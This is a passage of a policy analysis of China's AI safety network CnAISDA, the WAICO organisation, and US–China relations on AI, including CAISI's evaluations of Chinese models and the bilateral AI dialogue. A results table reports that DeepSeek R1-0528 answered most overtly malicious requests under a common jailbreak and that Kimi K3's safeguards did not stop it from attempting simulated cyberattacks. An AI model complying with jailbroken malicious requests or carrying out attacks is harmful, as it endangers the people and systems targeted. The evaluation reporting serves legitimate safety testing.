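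Yao opened the dialogue by describing Tsinghua's work on automating evaluations, and argued that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a "maturity model" for AI safety capabilities. The participants then discussed evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of AI safety research institutions. Much of this overlaps with the work of the Network, whose members met in Seoul the same month.

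The organisers do not name any foreign institute, report any agreement or say who was in the delegations. A delegation to a large technology conference can include business people and academics as well as officials, so a British delegate did not necessarily represent the British government, let alone UK AISI. Staff from foreign institutes may have attended, and the organisers may not have mentioned them because the meeting was private. But CnAISDA wants recognition from those institutes, so it would have had good reason to mention them.

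Outside observers nevertheless saw progress at the conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo described China's laboratories, standards bodies and governance institutes as a potentially important counterpart for international cooperation. He thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory was perhaps the most technically capable evaluator among them. But the laboratory also develops its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can require Chinese companies to give it access to their models before release. A foreign institute interested in testing might still find it more useful than CnAISDA, which has no testers of its own.

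Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor, found that several Chinese contacts supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin expected proposals on cyber, biological and chemical misuse to do better in China than proposals about losing control of AI, which Chinese developers largely did not treat as a priority. Misuse is also central to foreign institutes' testing, so it may be the easiest subject to start with.

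### WAICO and the choice of partners

China's largest diplomatic step on AI in July 2026 was the founding of WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It did not involve the safety institutes. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July, two days before the closed-door dialogue. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation at WAIC a year earlier. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) presents it as a response to calls from the Global South, and Graylin and colleagues likewise say its purpose is to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries.

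Graylin names ten founding members besides China: Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. None of them belongs to the Network, and no major Western democracy signed. Graylin was waiting to see whether any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would ask for even observer status, which suggests that none had joined. If so, only Kenya and Singapore could belong to both organisations.

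Graylin does not mention any role for CnAISDA in WAICO, and the organisers of CnAISDA's dialogue do not mention WAICO, although it had been founded in the same city two days earlier. The two bodies could complement each other, with WAICO handling relations between governments and CnAISDA those between experts, but there is no public sign of this so far.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues suggested that the American shift away from AI safety might leave a gap in international leadership, which China could partly fill by working with receptive countries. They mentioned Britain and Singapore as possible partners for CnAISDA. No such partnership has taken an organised form. Britain became coordinator of the existing Network, to which Singapore and the EU still belong, while China founded a separate organisation, WAICO, with mostly different countries. After WAIC 2026, Triolo described China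 as building a "parallel" system for evaluating frontier models, alongside those of the US, the UK, Japan and Singapore.

Graylin advises other countries not to boycott WAICO and suggests that they seek observer status or join technical work on evaluation standards. This could give Network members another way to work with Chinese evaluators without having to recognise CnAISDA as a counterpart.

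## Relations with the United States

CAISI and CnAISDA have no publicly known contact, though their staff may have met privately. CAISI's reports on Chinese models do not mention CnAISDA, and CnAISDA's accounts of its events do not name CAISI, although American delegates attended the association's closed-door dialogue in July 2026. Private experts from the two countries do meet, for example at the workshop that Tsinghua centres and the Carnegie Endowment co-hosted. The two governments set up a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, but neither has announced a role for its institute in it.

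### American policy after the Paris summit

CnAISDA launched on the same day that the new US administration set out its approach to AI. In a speech to the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. He plainly had China in mind, though he did not name it. The US then declined to sign the summit's final statement, which China signed.

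When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI that June, it also changed the institute's tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) lists the new ones. CAISI compares the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, tracks the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It is also the government's main contact for American companies that want their models tested. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

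None of this forbids CAISI from meeting a Chinese institute, but it makes China a subject of CAISI's work rather than a partner. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to have difficulty engaging the US. They cited hawkish attitudes in both countries, the US administration's preference for talking about opportunity rather than safety, and uncertainty about whether CAISI would survive. CAISI has since been actively testing Chinese models, so its survival is no longer the main difficulty.

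### The listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris launch, the Commerce Department put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. The department cited China's military modernisation. BAAI objected that it was a non-profit research body and asked the department to withdraw the decision.

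The list requires a licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department normally refuses to grant one. The rules also cover American items that a company in a third country passes on. "Technology" includes unpublished technical know-how, so an engineer could break the rules by sharing it in a meeting or an email.

Many dealings with BAAI remain legal. The list does not freeze BAAI's assets or forbid Americans to meet its staff, speak at its conferences or use its models. Published research and most open-source software fall outside the export rules, so an American evaluator could discuss a published benchmark with BAAI without a licence. The listing applies only to BAAI, not to CnAISDA as a whole.

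BAAI's place on the Entity List may still deter technical exchange. In useful conversations, evaluators soon move from published methods to unpublished ones, such as how a tester got a model to show its full ability, and they would have to work out which details needed a licence. Many would probably decide the meeting was not worth the legal risk. The political problem is perhaps greater, because the Commerce Department runs both the Entity List and CAISI. If CAISI worked with a coalition that includes BAAI, one part of the department would be helping an organisation that another part treats as a military concern.

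Losing BAAI as a member would be awkward, given its red-teaming work with Singapore. CCID might also worry American officials. According to Singer and colleagues, it does military work, including testing services and converting innovations between military and civilian use.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test most leading Chinese models without asking anyone in China because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Its first major report, in September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

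Four later NIST reports are more restrained in tone. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is again about DeepSeek. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI produced *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the British institute.

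| Model | Published | Capabilities | Safeguards and political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind older US models on cyber and software tasks | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
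| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | No results given |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks |

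CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fits these values to the results from all the benchmarks, gives each of five fields equal weight, and converts the abilities into scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200-point gap triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. CAISI then looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

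DeepSeek reported more flattering results, which put its model level with American models that were about two months old. Both sets of results could be accurate, because they come largely from different benchmarks. NIST reports that DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one public mathematics test, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to favour American models. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

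Unpublished tests are in one respect more trustworthy, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. But Chinese evaluators cannot repeat these tests, so they have to trust CAISI's report of a result that a US cabinet member may use to promote American products.

None of the reports mentions help from the developers or CnAISDA, or includes a Chinese reply. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented cloud computers. It is less clear how the two institutes got access to Kimi K3, since they published their results before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the model for download. NIST says only that the way the model was hosted limited the choice of tests.

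The Kimi K3 report also shows that the British and American institutes work more closely with each other than with China. The two institutes tested the Chinese model together within a week of its release. CnAISDA, which claims to be their Chinese counterpart, had no known part in the work.

### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China held official talks on AI before CnAISDA was founded. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's first meeting with Xi after returning to office, in South Korea in October 2025, dealt mainly with trade and produced no agreement on AI.

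Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington summit, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to the Chinese account of the summit, Xi said the countries could continue this dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

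The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

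It is unclear how the incident channel will work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that the governments had not said which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two months later the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

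The plan closest to the institutes' work emerged on 10 November, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). CAISI does this kind of testing for the US government, so it would be an obvious choice, but Bessent does not appear to have mentioned it or any Chinese institute.

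The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November also do not mention an institute. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The vaguer Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control of the technology, but it does not mention an agreement on military AI. Neither account reports whether the session of the dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

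The institutes may be missing from the talks partly because of which departments are involved. Bessent's Treasury has publicly led for the US, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. On the Chinese side, the first talks took place within the commerce ministry's trade consultations, while the official who confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA came from the National Development and Reform Commission. The people running the talks therefore have no particular reason to think of either institute first.

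### The case for and against technical contact

Bessent, speaking for the administration, argued that the two countries should cooperate because they face shared risks and need to avoid misunderstandings between their systems. This argument most directly supports contact between governments, but an incident channel also needs technical experts. If one side reports that a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own, the other needs to know how the testers reached that conclusion.

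CAISI's findings on DeepSeek may also depend on how the tests were run. NIST acknowledges that CAISI's scores on a popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because instructions, supporting software and computing budgets differ. The Network's first joint test had the same problem. American and Chinese evaluators have at least one tool in common. CAISI used Britain's Inspect software for part of its DeepSeek tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used it for its own evaluations.

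Singer and colleagues also argue for dealing with CnAISDA in particular, because its leading experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and interested in common standards, and because talking to them would help foreigners understand where Chinese policy is going.

The main argument against contact is that knowledge about testing is dual-use. A team that knows how to make a model find and exploit software flaws can use that knowledge to defend a network or attack one. Singer's 2024 advice to the British government included a similar warning. The administration makes its own version of this argument. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data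 centres that Chinese customers can rent.

Trump's position also limits what officials can offer. After the September summit, he was reluctant to add guardrails because the US might lose its lead, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, as Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports. An exchange about testing methods would not require either government to accept new rules, which is probably why Bessent could propose one.

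The other objection is that CnAISDA's authority is uncertain, since Singer and colleagues found its exact relationship with the government unclear. This is a serious problem for an incident channel, which needs officials who can act quickly on a warning. It matters less for an exchange of methods, because CnAISDA could introduce CAISI to the members that run evaluations, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

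The worry about leaks is strongest for unpublished cyber and biological tests and much weaker for public material. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same published benchmark on the same open-weight model and compare scores without revealing secrets. Leaving out BAAI would also make the Entity List less of an obstacle. The remaining obstacle would be political, because Lutnick and CAISI's official task list both describe Chinese AI as an adversary's.
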